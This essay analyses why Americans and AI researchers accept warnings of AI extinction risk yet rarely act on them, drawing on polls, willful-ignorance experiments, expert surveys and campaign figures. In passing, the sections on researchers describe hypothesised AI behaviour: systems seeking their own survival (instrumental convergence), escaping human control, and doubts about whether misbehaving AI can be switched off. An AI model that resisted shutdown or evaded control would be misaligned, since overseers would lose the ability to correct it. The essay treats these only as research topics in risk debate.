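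Jain thinks the danger will seem theoretical to voters until they see it affect their own lives, and that opinion could then move quickly. He compares it with abortion. Ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular in advance, but polls showed how badly this would hurt Republicans only after the Supreme Court ended it. In most industries, voters in Jain's poll opposed a ban on automation. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. If he is right, a disaster would raise AI's rank much more than a warning would.

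Polls taken after September have so far found widespread concern about the pace of AI, but have not shown it to be a top priority for voters. In early October, an Economist/YouGov poll found that 71% of registered voters thought AI was advancing too quickly. The same poll found that inflation, the top issue for four years, had reached a new high in importance (YouGov, *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue*, 2026). At the end of the month, Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) listed the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran as voters' top priorities. AI may have risen from a very low priority to a fairly low one, which a list of the leading issues would not show.

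In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the November midterm elections. Of those asked, 93% named inflation and 6% named AI or data centres. Staff who think voters don't care about AI have little reason to press their bosses for a law on it, so a worried voter has less reason to think that writing to a legislator would help.

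### Control

Large majorities of Americans support oversight of AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (together, AP-NORC) ran in late September. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

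Pollsters have mostly asked whether people want the government to control AI, rather than whether they expect it to succeed. The closest they come to measuring that expectation is asking about trust. About 4 in 10 of the AP-NORC respondents trusted neither party on AI, nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally, and the rest were divided between the two. Even among people who identified with a party, only about half thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI. Distrust was just as clear before the warnings. In July Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, and in March The Washington Times (2026) reported an NBC News poll in which voters trusted neither party to handle the issues AI will create.

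Trust is a rough stand-in for efficacy. A voter who distrusts both parties might think a strict law would work well if it passed. In the terms used earlier, her response efficacy is high and her political efficacy is low. Another voter might trust her party completely but think American law is useless because China will keep developing AI anyway. A pollster who asked only about trust would misjudge both voters.

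In an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov survey, 63% of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, mentioned the film *Terminator* in an interview with the Associated Press and then said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Theusch seems to give the risk of uncontrollable AI low priority and to feel powerless over it, although one man's remarks can't show how common that is.

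Support for particular policies depends heavily on how pollsters describe them. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five polls. In mid-September, CBS News and YouGov asked what American companies should do about the speed of AI research; 12% said stop and 43% said slow down. About a week later, Quinnipiac asked about stopping or slowing the development of "powerful" systems "until their safety can be evaluated"; 30% said stop and 47% said slow down.

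| Poll | Stop | Slow down | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News and YouGov, 16 to 18 September | 12% | 43% | 55% |
| Quinnipiac, 24 to 27 September | 30% | 47% | 77% |

Opinion is unlikely to have moved 22 points in a week. Quinnipiac's wording included a purpose and an end for the pause, which may have made the pause look more likely to achieve something. It also mentioned safety, which few people oppose. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving each wording to a random half of one sample.

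### Do people believe the people who warn them?

People could reasonably wonder why an AI company would warn them that AI might kill everyone. In the POLITICO poll, 26% thought that AI leaders issued such warnings as marketing, to make their products seem more powerful or important. About half thought that the leaders genuinely believed the warnings.

Landymore calls the sceptics a loud minority and concludes that the public largely accepts what the leaders are saying. That goes too far, because people can think that a chief executive is honestly frightened and still think he is wrong. They may also believe him about the danger and distrust him about everything else. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. In Gallup's survey, only 27% trusted businesses even to some extent to use AI responsibly.

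Most people who distrust AI companies still worry about the danger. Quinnipiac asked the same people about both, and found that 74% distrusted the companies and 73% were concerned about human survival. Even with the smallest possible overlap, 47% of Americans would be in both groups. Distrust probably makes the danger seem worse to many people, since the companies they distrust are building AI. When YouGov had an AI interviewer hold open conversations with Americans about AI, 32% of them discussed corporate responsibility, mostly in negative terms.

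The sales-pitch theory would explain some disengagement if the 26% who hold it were largely the same people as the 22% who see little or no risk. Public First could check this by comparing each respondent's two answers. If people who hold the theory were as likely as others to see a serious risk, it would be a complaint about the companies rather than a reason to ignore the danger.

Party also affects which messengers people believe. Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising concerns about AI, and later called fears of extinction a hoax. In the POLITICO poll, 60% of his voters still saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters, and equal shares of both groups thought destruction almost certain. The gap was wider on a pause, which 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters favoured. Some Trump voters apparently accept the warning but follow him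 on policy.

### Did nothing happen?

SmarterArticles argues that if Americans really held the belief, there would be petitions with tens of millions of signatures, sustained pressure on Congress, boycotts and a bloc of single-issue voters. The essay appeared on 12 October, less than five weeks after the resignation. The convictions it cites as having built movements, such as support for same-sex marriage and opposition to smoking in public places, took years or decades to do so.

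The essay calls the march of about 300 people in London its most exact measure. But the march took place in February, more than six months before the September warnings, and in a different country from the polls, so it can't show how Americans reacted in the autumn. It does show that the movement was small at the start of the year.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on 23 September to ban artificial superintelligence, with penalties modelled on those for illegal work on nuclear weapons. They had announced it on 3 September, five days before the resignation, so the public reaction didn't produce it. After the POLITICO poll came out, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quoted Senator Chris Van Hollen calling for mandatory safeguards and testing. Protesters gathered outside OpenAI's developer conference in San Francisco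 on 29 September. Hendrix cites a Washington Post report that Democrats had "seized on" Trump's resistance to regulation as a line of attack in the midterms.

Politicians tend to attack where they think voters will respond, so that last item is a modest sign that the warnings had some political effect, though it is hard to tell how much. The Democrats won the midterms on 3 November, but the day before the vote EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI among voters' concerns. An unpopular economy is enough to explain most midterm defeats.

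Opposition to data centres, the buildings that house the computers behind AI, is the clearest case of the public acting on AI. In a separate poll that EconoTimes describes, 72% opposed having one in their community, and Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres had taken a prominent role in major election races. Residents can go to a planning meeting and try to stop a data centre from being built. People oppose them for many reasons, such as noise and electricity bills, and few may be thinking about extinction. But the opposition is evidence against the idea that Americans are too apathetic or numb to act on anything to do with AI. They seem willing to act when the harm is nearby and someone local has the power to prevent it.

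SmarterArticles also finds it telling that people who fear AI keep using it. In the October 2025 survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Using AI while fearing it is less contradictory than it seems, because one person who gives up a useful chatbot loses its help and reduces the risk of extinction by almost nothing.

Better evidence would come from weekly counts of calls to congressional offices, petition signatures and donations from August to October. Polls can't replace these counts, because people take far fewer actions than they say they will. Without the counts, any claim about whether the public took the kind of action that matters most is a guess.

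### The five explanations

At most about a quarter of the public openly disbelieves in AI risk, judging by the 22% who saw little or no risk and the 25% of Quinnipiac's respondents who were not concerned. Milder doubt is probably more common. Only 27% of Jain's voters called extinction likely, so many people who see a "moderate risk" may think of it as they do a plane crash, possible but not worth planning around.

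Some of the 22% will have studied the arguments and rejected them. The polls don't show how many. Gallup found that 70% of Americans call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, but someone can know a lot about using chatbots without having heard an argument about losing control of AI.

Low priority is the best-supported explanation for disengagement. It appears in Gallup's open question and Jain's poll before September and in the rankings after it, and Jain's poll shows it in the same people who hold the belief. But a low rank partly describes disengagement rather than explaining it. Someone might rank AI ninth because she cares more about eight other things, because she sees nothing that anyone can do about it, or because she has trained herself not to think about it. Respondents to an open question name what they have been thinking about, so people who avoid thinking about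 AI are less likely to mention it.

People may disengage from AI risk because they have nothing useful to do about it. This explanation fits the widespread distrust of parties and companies, but that evidence is indirect. It would be stronger if people who thought the government could control AI also ranked the issue higher. Even then, the causation could go the other way, since people who care about an issue are more likely to know of a policy that might work.

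### Why a survey cannot show avoidance

The polls show that many more people believe in the danger than treat it as urgent. Jain's poll is the strongest evidence for this because it compares two answers from each person, while the other comparisons are between one sample's beliefs and another sample's priorities. None of the polls shows that people are avoiding the subject.

Suppose that 100 people in each of two towns think extinction from AI is quite likely and have done nothing about it. In the first town, they are busy and seldom think about it. In the second, they change the channel whenever it comes up. Both groups tell a pollster that the danger is real, that they are somewhat concerned and that inflation matters more, so the published figures for the two towns are identical. The poll can't detect avoidance in the strict sense because the pollster hasn't offered either group free information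 to turn down.

Asking people whether they avoid news about AI would help a little, but it would miss those who don't notice that they do it and count some who skip the news because it bores them. If worried people reported reading less about AI, the pollster still couldn't tell whether worry had put them off reading or whether reading would have calmed them.

Polls also miss some people. Suppose that 650 people in a sample of 1,000 see at least a moderate risk from AI, and that 100 of those 650 hang up as soon as the interviewer mentions AI because they can't stand the subject. The pollster then reports that 550 out of 900, or 61%, see at least a moderate risk. This is close to the true 65%, even though the poll includes none of the people who were avoiding the subject. Pollsters who put the AI questions in the middle of a long survey about other things lose fewer of these people, and could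 learn more about avoidance by reporting how many quit at that point compared with the questions on either side.

A pollster could go further by offering a free summary of the evidence on AI risk at the end of the questionnaire and recording who opens it. Most of those who declined would at least know what the summary was about, since 78% of Americans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center in the summer that they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. To find out why they declined, the pollster would have to describe the summary differently to randomly chosen groups, as in the experiment proposed earlier.

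## Studies and reports of people who work on AI

Practitioners, the people who build, study, deploy or govern AI systems, usually know more about the danger than voters answering a poll. They also have more to lose by taking it seriously, such as a salary, company shares or a career they enjoy. Bénabou's model of shared denial, described earlier, predicts the most denial among people like them, who depend on their colleagues' success and can't easily leave.

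Unlike the pollsters, economists have often run experiments in which people can turn down free information. These experiments study willful ignorance, which means refusing to learn something that would bring an unwelcome duty.

### A game with a hidden payment

The best-known of these experiments comes from Dana, Weber and Kuang's *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2006). Two people are paired anonymously. One of them, the chooser, picks between two options that set what both are paid, and her partner has no say. In the open version, option A pays the chooser $6 and her partner $1, while option B pays each of them $5. About 74% of choosers picked B, the fair option.

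In the hidden version, the chooser still gets $6 for A and $5 for B, but a coin toss has determined which of two columns applies to her partner.

| Option | Chooser gets | Partner gets, if their interests conflict | Partner gets, if their interests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

Choosers could click a button to find out for free which column applied, but about half didn't. When the interests conflicted, everyone who hadn't clicked took the $6, while 75% of those who had clicked gave up the dollar. Fair choices fell from 74% to 37%.

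Ignorance makes a good excuse here because a chooser who doesn't look expects her partner to get $3 on average from either option, so taking the extra dollar seems to hurt nobody. An engineer who hasn't read a safety evaluation is in a similar position, because she can still hope the results are good. If they are, releasing the product on time suits everyone, but if they are bad, she ought to argue for a delay that would annoy her boss.

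People may also choose not to click because clicking takes effort and delays the payment, or because people tend to judge harm done by inaction less harshly. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tried to remove these explanations. Choosers had to open one of two folders, one marked as revealing the partner's payments and the other as not revealing them, so both choices took the same effort. The experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. About 53% still opened the folder that didn't reveal the payments, and when interests conflicted, fair choices fell from 78% in the open version to 22% in the hidden one. The experiment had only 27 choosers, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

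Linh Vu, Margarita Leib and their colleagues later combined many such experiments in *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), which covers 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. About 40% of people avoided learning the consequences of their choices. Vu and Leib report in Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know* that 55% chose generously when the experimenters told them the consequences, compared with 39% when they could avoid finding out.

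### Excuses and inattention

Vu and Leib infer that at least some of the ignorance is deliberate, because people who asked for the information were seven percentage points more likely to be generous than people who got it automatically. If people had skipped the information at random, the two groups should have been equally generous.

That inference isn't fully supported, because people who would take the $6 whatever it did to their partner have no use for the information. If they don't look, those who do look will be more generous on average, even if nobody avoided the information to have an excuse for being selfish.

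In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2023) improved the test by giving the chooser's payment to a third person and keeping the rest of the game the same. A chooser who earns nothing from either option has no selfish choice to excuse. If people stayed ignorant mainly to have an excuse, most of the ignorance should have disappeared.

Across six studies, 62% to 73% of people avoided the information in the original game, compared with 41% to 56% when two other people got the money. By this estimate, people's wish not to look selfish, to themselves or others, accounted for 14% to 34% of the avoidance. The table shows the results of the fifth study, which had about 200 participants in each version.

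| Version of the game | Chose without looking |
|---|---|
| Chooser and partner get the money, as in the original | 65% |
| Two other people get the money | 56% |
| The chooser gets both payments | 55% |
| As in the original, but the chooser must first say whether she wants to look | 21% |

The third row is odd because the people in it passed up information about their own earnings. With the amounts Exley and Kessler used, someone who always took A without looking would earn 90 cents on average, compared with $1.05 for someone who looked first. These people had no reason to want an excuse for losing 15 cents, so they probably weren't paying much attention or wanted to finish quickly.

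The last row shows that requiring an answer makes a large difference. When people had to say yes or no to the information, only 21% said no. Even they may not have wanted an excuse, because in another of the studies 20% to 25% declined when looking could only help the other players and cost the chooser nothing. Larson and Capra's choosers also had to answer, and about half said no, but Exley and Kessler's study had many more people and deserves more weight.

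Exley and Kessler also found that some people avoided bad news. When they changed the payments so that looking could never reveal a worse situation or force a choice between two people, avoidance fell from 54% to 44% in the version where only others got the money.

If practitioners behave like these participants, most engineers who haven't opened a safety evaluation left it unread because nobody asked whether they wanted to read it, not because they were hiding from it or protecting their conscience. Practitioners may behave differently, though, because they stand to lose much more than a dollar. When the stakes were raised tenfold, the share that Exley and Kessler attribute to excuses stayed within its usual range, at 29%, but the stakes were still only a few dollars.

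### Loan officers and their AI

*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) reports an experiment on willful ignorance in decisions made with AI. Participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender and made decisions about real $10,000 loans with the help of an AI that predicted which borrowers would default. They could look at the prediction, and many could also look at an explanation of how the AI had reached it. Some explanations revealed that the AI marked borrowers down for being female or not white. People who saw this were more likely to overrule the AI, even though its recommendation was the most profitable.

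Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, which describes an earlier version of Chan's paper, reports that about 80% of participants looked at the predictions but only about 45% looked at the explanations. Participants who earned a bonus if the borrower repaid were more eager than the others to see the predictions and less eager to see the explanations. When Chan drew attention to fairness, the participants with this bonus were about ten percentage points more likely to skip the explanation.

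When Chan replaced the borrowers' demographic details with arbitrary ones, the difference almost vanished. That is good evidence of willful ignorance, because people who were just hurrying to earn their bonus would have skipped the arbitrary explanations too. But the bonus accounts for only a small part of the skipping. About 55% of people skipped the explanations overall, so many of them must have had nothing to gain from ignorance.

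In Chan's second experiment, participants made a mistake that looks like avoidance. An AI had labelled a loan high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the employment gap was the reason. Chan then told them that the borrower had spent that time earning a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap was the reason, they now knew that the AI had wrongly counted it against the borrower. But they offered 25.6% less, and offered more only after Chan had explained this reasoning to them.

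A product manager who knows how customers use a model could easily think she has less need to read its safety evaluation, but that knowledge would help her judge which results matter.

### How dangerous AI researchers think AI is

Willful ignorance requires at least a suspicion that the news might be bad. How many practitioners have that suspicion?

The usual figure for existential risk from AI comes from a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Kestin and Soares report that 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5%, but a minority gave much higher numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used these answers for comparison in November 2026, although three years is a long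 time in this field. Its main result is that 241 language models, given the same question, had a median estimate of 10% and agreed with each other far more than the researchers had. These results may reflect the texts the models learned from more than the danger.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the survey and discusses effective altruism, a movement that counts AI among the main threats to humanity's existence. It also covers critics who think the movement's speculative scenarios distract people from discrimination, privacy and labour rights.

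In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts defends its survey method. Everyone who completed the survey answered two questions about outcomes like extinction, and there were four wordings in all. The median was 5% for three wordings and 10% for the fourth, which is good evidence that the result didn't come from one strange question. It doesn't show that the people who answered were typical of those who didn't. Kestin and Soares's Harvard audience gave much higher estimates than the researchers. Kestin and Soares attribute the difference partly to self-selection, and partly to changes in the wording and the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

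In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The concern is that AI systems that improve AI could speed up progress beyond anyone's control.

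Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that progress would become explosive. If self-interest led people to deny the danger, one might expect the opposite, because company staff have more money at stake. But someone who owns shares in an AI company may like to think that its products are about to transform the world. Self-interest could therefore also encourage belief in explosive progress and the danger that comes with it. Company researchers may also know more, because they see unreleased systems.

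### What researchers have read, and what they reject

Severin Field's earlier survey of 111 experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, is the most useful source on why practitioners do not worry more. The respondents were mostly academics, with some engineers and a few safety researchers. The table shows how many respondents agreed with each of five survey statements before reading anything, and each group's average response on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

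| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
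| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both of the first two statements. Someone can consistently think that a risk deserves her profession's attention and that people exaggerate it, and she may leave the work to colleagues who specialise in it. Few experts thought safety work was a waste of time. People in industry were the least likely to think so, although there were at most about 18 of them.

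The experts' written comments contain arguments, which show that they have thought about the question. One said that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all". Another accepted that AI could do great harm but expected it to come slowly, through fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons, rather than from a machine that escapes control. A third, after one of the readings, objected to extrapolating from past progress and pointed out that the same method would eventually predict impossibly small transistors.

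Field suspects that scepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it. Of the experts surveyed, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different aims tend to seek the same things, such as their own survival. Those who knew the term were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks.

The correlation was only −0.23, however, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Some of the correlation probably comes from safety researchers, who both know the term and worry about AI risk. Researchers may also not know a specialist term for reasons other than avoidance. In the same survey, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in machine learning theory that they had no reason to fear.

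A different pattern is more suggestive of motivated belief. Experts who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, averaging 3.4 out of 5, while those who wanted nobody ever to build AGI averaged 1.8. Whether an off switch would work is a technical question, so what a person wants shouldn't affect their answer. But the causation may well run the other way, because someone who trusts the off switch has less reason to want a delay. To find out, a researcher would have to change either the preference or the belief and see whether the other changed too, as in the legal-case experiment described earlier.

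The survey also had a low response rate, which Field estimates at 10% of the 1,090 people emailed. If only half of the others think researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, the figure for everyone invited would be about 53% instead of 77%. People who can't face the subject and people who think it is nonsense would both be especially likely to delete an email about AI safety.

### Resigned acceptance

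Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson (2026) studied denial in *Risk Denial in the Age of AI* by interviewing 13 people from finance, technology, public administration and civil society for about half an hour each. Each participant read a scenario in which AI caused a crisis, such as a blackout or a leak of personal data, and later a related newspaper headline. The researchers made all the scenarios negative on purpose, to provoke fear and with it the defensive reactions they wanted to study.

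Meier and colleagues mostly found what they call reluctant acceptance, rather than outright denial. Participants knew about some of the risks but pushed them into the background because they saw no alternative and felt they had no control. One asked, "Why expend the effort?" This response would be expected from people with low efficacy, and the finding is stronger evidence because the study's design favoured finding denial.

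The participants were a convenience sample, not a sample of people who build AI. They became more negative about AI during the interview. Agreement that AI is good for humanity fell from 4.7 to 3.3 out of 10 after the scenario, and support for stricter regulation rose from 8.3 to 9.4. The study had no comparison group, so the effect of the scenarios can't be separated from the effect of spending half an hour with researchers who were plainly interested in the risks.

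Some of the study's evidence of bias is also questionable. Meier and colleagues cite the remark "I do not perceive it as a significant risk", from someone who expected AI mainly to benefit their work, as an example of optimism bias. But the speaker may be right. Showing bias requires some way of knowing what an unbiased person in the same job would expect, and the study had no way to establish this.

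An engineer at an AI company could easily feel the same powerlessness. She can raise a concern at a meeting, but if her manager overrules her, she can only drop it or leave. After dropping several concerns, she may stop looking for new ones, and this looks like indifference to a colleague who doesn't know the history.

### The insiders of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI before he joined Anthropic, made headlines in September when he resigned. Ball quotes his post, which accuses both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Coxon also claimed to speak for colleagues, saying that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, supported him and put the probability that AI would wipe out humanity in the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who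 won a Nobel prize for his work in developing AI, called that estimate "not unreasonable" on British television.

Coxon's statement about colleagues is partly factual. The 2023 median of 5% means that at least half of the researchers who answered didn't rule out AI causing something like extinction. The survey doesn't support his date, the end of the decade, because the question named no year. It also covered AI researchers in general, and staff at the leading companies may well be more worried.

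Ball finds it odd that a junior researcher's resignation set off such a panic, since writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom had made the same claims for years. He complains that journalists hardly asked where the estimates came from and assumed that the people who make a technology must know best. He has a point, because being able to build a language model doesn't make someone good at forecasting the fate of humanity. But this applies equally to engineers who are sure that there is no danger. Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy making the same argument from the other side of the debate, that experts in one branch of AI aren't necessarily experts in its safety. If both are right, neither Coxon's fear nor his calmer colleagues' confidence is strong evidence about the danger.

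A worried researcher who resigns with a post on social media may become news, but researchers who worry quietly or think the risk is overblown don't. If one worried researcher in 30 eventually speaks out, one resignation is about what a company with 30 worried researchers would produce. If one in 300 does, the same resignation would suggest about 300 worried researchers. Nobody knows the rate, so one case can't show how common the worry is. A second statement in support is weaker evidence than it seems, because the publicity around the first helped to prompt it.

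Public statements are an especially poor guide to avoidance, because a person who avoids thinking about the danger won't write a post about it. Bengio could give the account described earlier, of how he looked the other way, only because he had stopped doing so. People who still avoid the subject have left no such accounts.

### Disagreeing, staying and looking away

A practitioner who carries on with her job after hearing the warnings may therefore be doing one of several reasonable things.

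An expert who is not worried about AI risk may have examined the arguments and rejected them. The comments in Field's survey give reasons for doing so, and some make predictions. One expert wrote that language models lack the reasoning needed to produce new knowledge. Now that models have begun to produce it, someone who held that view because of the evidence should have become more worried, or at least have dropped the argument. Someone who held it for comfort would probably have found a new objection and kept the conclusion. A researcher could check this by interviewing the same experts every year and recording which reasons they gave up and what they replaced them with. One change of argument would mean little, since people can have several good reasons for a view, but someone who keeps the same conclusion after five of their arguments have failed is probably not relying on the arguments.

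An employee of an AI company may believe the warnings and stay because she thinks she can reduce the risk from inside. Suppose she thinks her safety work lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million. Across eight billion people, that is an expected 8,000 lives saved, far more than most careers save. If she resigned, the company might replace her with someone less careful. But if she also thinks a public resignation has one chance in a thousand of leading to a law that lowers the risk by a percentage point, then resigning would lower the risk by an expected one in 100,000, ten times as much as staying.

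The answer depends on numbers that she has to guess, and her pay gives her a reason to guess in one direction, though that doesn't prove her wrong. Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% while he worked at Anthropic, so a person can stay at an AI company and still face the danger. But Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely, which suggests that staying limits what even famous employees feel free to say.

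A sincere insider differs from an avoider in wanting to know whether her plan is working. If she stays to make the company safer, she needs to know whether managers act on her advice, so she has good reason to read the evaluations where she could find out. She should also be able to say in advance what would make her leave, such as the company releasing a model that her own team had judged unsafe. An insider who has never asked whether her work changed a decision is harder to believe, though she may just be busy.

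Distress is another reason people disengage, and it could affect those who take the danger most seriously. In the attention model described earlier, a safety researcher suffers more from her belief in the danger than other believers do, because her work keeps it on her mind. She could leave the field exhausted without changing her estimate of the danger. Bengio's account of his own distress can't show how common this is, and safety workers also burn out for the reasons other people do, such as long hours and bad managers. Comparing people who leave safety teams with people who leave other teams at the same company would help separate these causes. If distress about the danger were the cause, the former safety staff should more often say that they now avoid news about AI but still believe the danger is real.

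An experiment could separate willful ignorance from other reasons for avoiding information. Researchers could offer staff at AI companies a free two-page summary of a safety evaluation of their own product, and tell a random half that anyone who reads it must then sign a statement saying whether the product is ready for release. Everyone would have to accept or decline the offer, since Exley and Kessler's results suggest that many people would otherwise ignore it.

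If 20% of staff refused the plain summary and 45% refused one they had to sign, the extra 25 points would be people who were willing to know but not to be responsible for knowing. Some of them might have an innocent reason, such as not feeling qualified to judge, so the researchers should run the same test with a summary about something harmless, such as the product's loading speed. If requiring a signature raised refusals by 25 points there too, staff would be avoiding paperwork. People who disagree with the warnings would be expected to read the summary and sign, as would those who stay to make the company safer, because signing gives them a chance to object.

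## Campaigns and workplaces that offer people something to do

Groups that warn the public about AI usually also ask people to do something, such as sign a petition or write to a legislator, and many publish how many did. None of the campaigns below withheld the request from a random part of its audience to see who would have acted anyway. Their figures therefore show how many people acted when a warning came with a request, but not whether a stronger sense of efficacy was the reason.

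### Videos and letters

ControlAI, a British non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, pays YouTube creators to cover the subject and offers an online tool for writing to legislators. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the videos on ControlAI's own channel drew a combined total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of the science series SciShow drew 1.8 million.

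People who visit ControlAI's channel have chosen the subject, like the Harvard audience described earlier. SciShow's viewers came for science, and some of them would probably rather not hear about extinction. YouTube shows creators what share of viewers is still watching at each moment. If viewers left the AI episode sooner than the same presenter's other episodes, that would be easily obtained evidence of avoidance in ordinary life, though some would leave out of boredom or disbelief.

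ControlAI (2026) reports that between December 2024 and January 2026, more than 30,000 people used the tools to send over 160,000 messages to American and British legislators, or about five per person. If all of these people had come from the two big videos, that would be about one sender per 110 views. The true rate is probably much lower, because ControlAI worked on 14 such videos and also recruits through a mailing list.

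*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026) estimates what the letters achieved in Britain. Its writers declare a conflict of interest because their group works with ControlAI. By May 2026, 125 members of the British parliaments and assemblies had signed ControlAI's statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. The writers credit 5 to 10 of those signatures directly to more than 10,000 emails from subscribers, or roughly one per 1,000 to 2,000 emails. When ControlAI's staff met politicians who did not already support the campaign, about half of them signed.

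This count may understate the effect of letters, since a politician who has received many of them may be more willing to accept a meeting. The same evaluation describes a 2005 campaign by Friends of the Earth in which about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch, and it became law in 2008. But more than 100 organisations backed that campaign, and the public already knew about climate change.

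ControlAI doesn't publish a budget alongside these results. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, a pitch for a training scheme, estimates that AI safety videos get about 120 minutes of viewing per dollar. The Future of Life Institute, another campaigning non-profit, planned to spend $100,000 a month on creators, which would buy 12 million minutes at that rate. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* argues that viewing time is the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. If each viewing lasts six minutes and one in 1,000 leads to a letter, a dollar buys 20 viewings and a letter costs $50. At 1,000 to 2,000 letters per British signature, each signature would cost $50,000 to $100,000. The viewing length and the letter rate are guesses, so this estimate is of little use until a campaign publishes its own figures.

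ControlAI could also test whether a sense of efficacy makes people more likely to write. It could send the same warning and link to the tool to all of its more than 200,000 mailing list subscribers, and include a paragraph on why a ban could work in a random half of the emails. If 2% of the people who didn't get the paragraph wrote, the experiment would reliably detect a rise to 2.2% among those who did.

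### Marches and petitions

PauseAI campaigns for a global pause in the development of the most advanced AI. Two people attended its first British protest in 2023 (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). On 28 February 2026 it marched through London with several other groups and put the turnout at more than 300 (PauseAI, 2026).

Fewer still came because of the risk of extinction. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI's British branch, says in his review *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026) that PauseAI and Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's present harms, were there in equal numbers. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes marchers worried about labour, democracy and art as well as safety. The total may have been higher, though, since Pull the Plug estimated 500.

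Tens of thousands of people joined PauseAI's British campaign within days of the insiders' warnings in September, according to Foot. On 21 November, about 1,000 people attended what PauseAI called its largest rally, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). Even if only 20,000 people had joined the campaign, at most one in 20 of them attended. American activists organised a walkout across 50 cities and college campuses on 20 October, but only about two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026).

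The timing of the September surge doesn't show whether people were responding to a new danger or a new remedy, because the public heard about both in the same week. PauseAI had offered the same demand and the same kind of protest for three years, which suggests that a greater threat moved people who already had something to do. But on 8 September, the day of the resignation, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in both countries to prohibit the technology.

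Miller says that attendance always follows the work organisers put in, and blames one poor turnout on having been busy. He cites London's consistently large protests as some evidence that his branch makes a difference, but adds that "there are a million confounders".

Petitions require less of people and get more names. The Future of Life Institute (2025) counted more than 15,000 signatures by 22 October 2025 on a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. A later listing on its site shows 134,015, apparently the new total. That growth came well before the September warnings.

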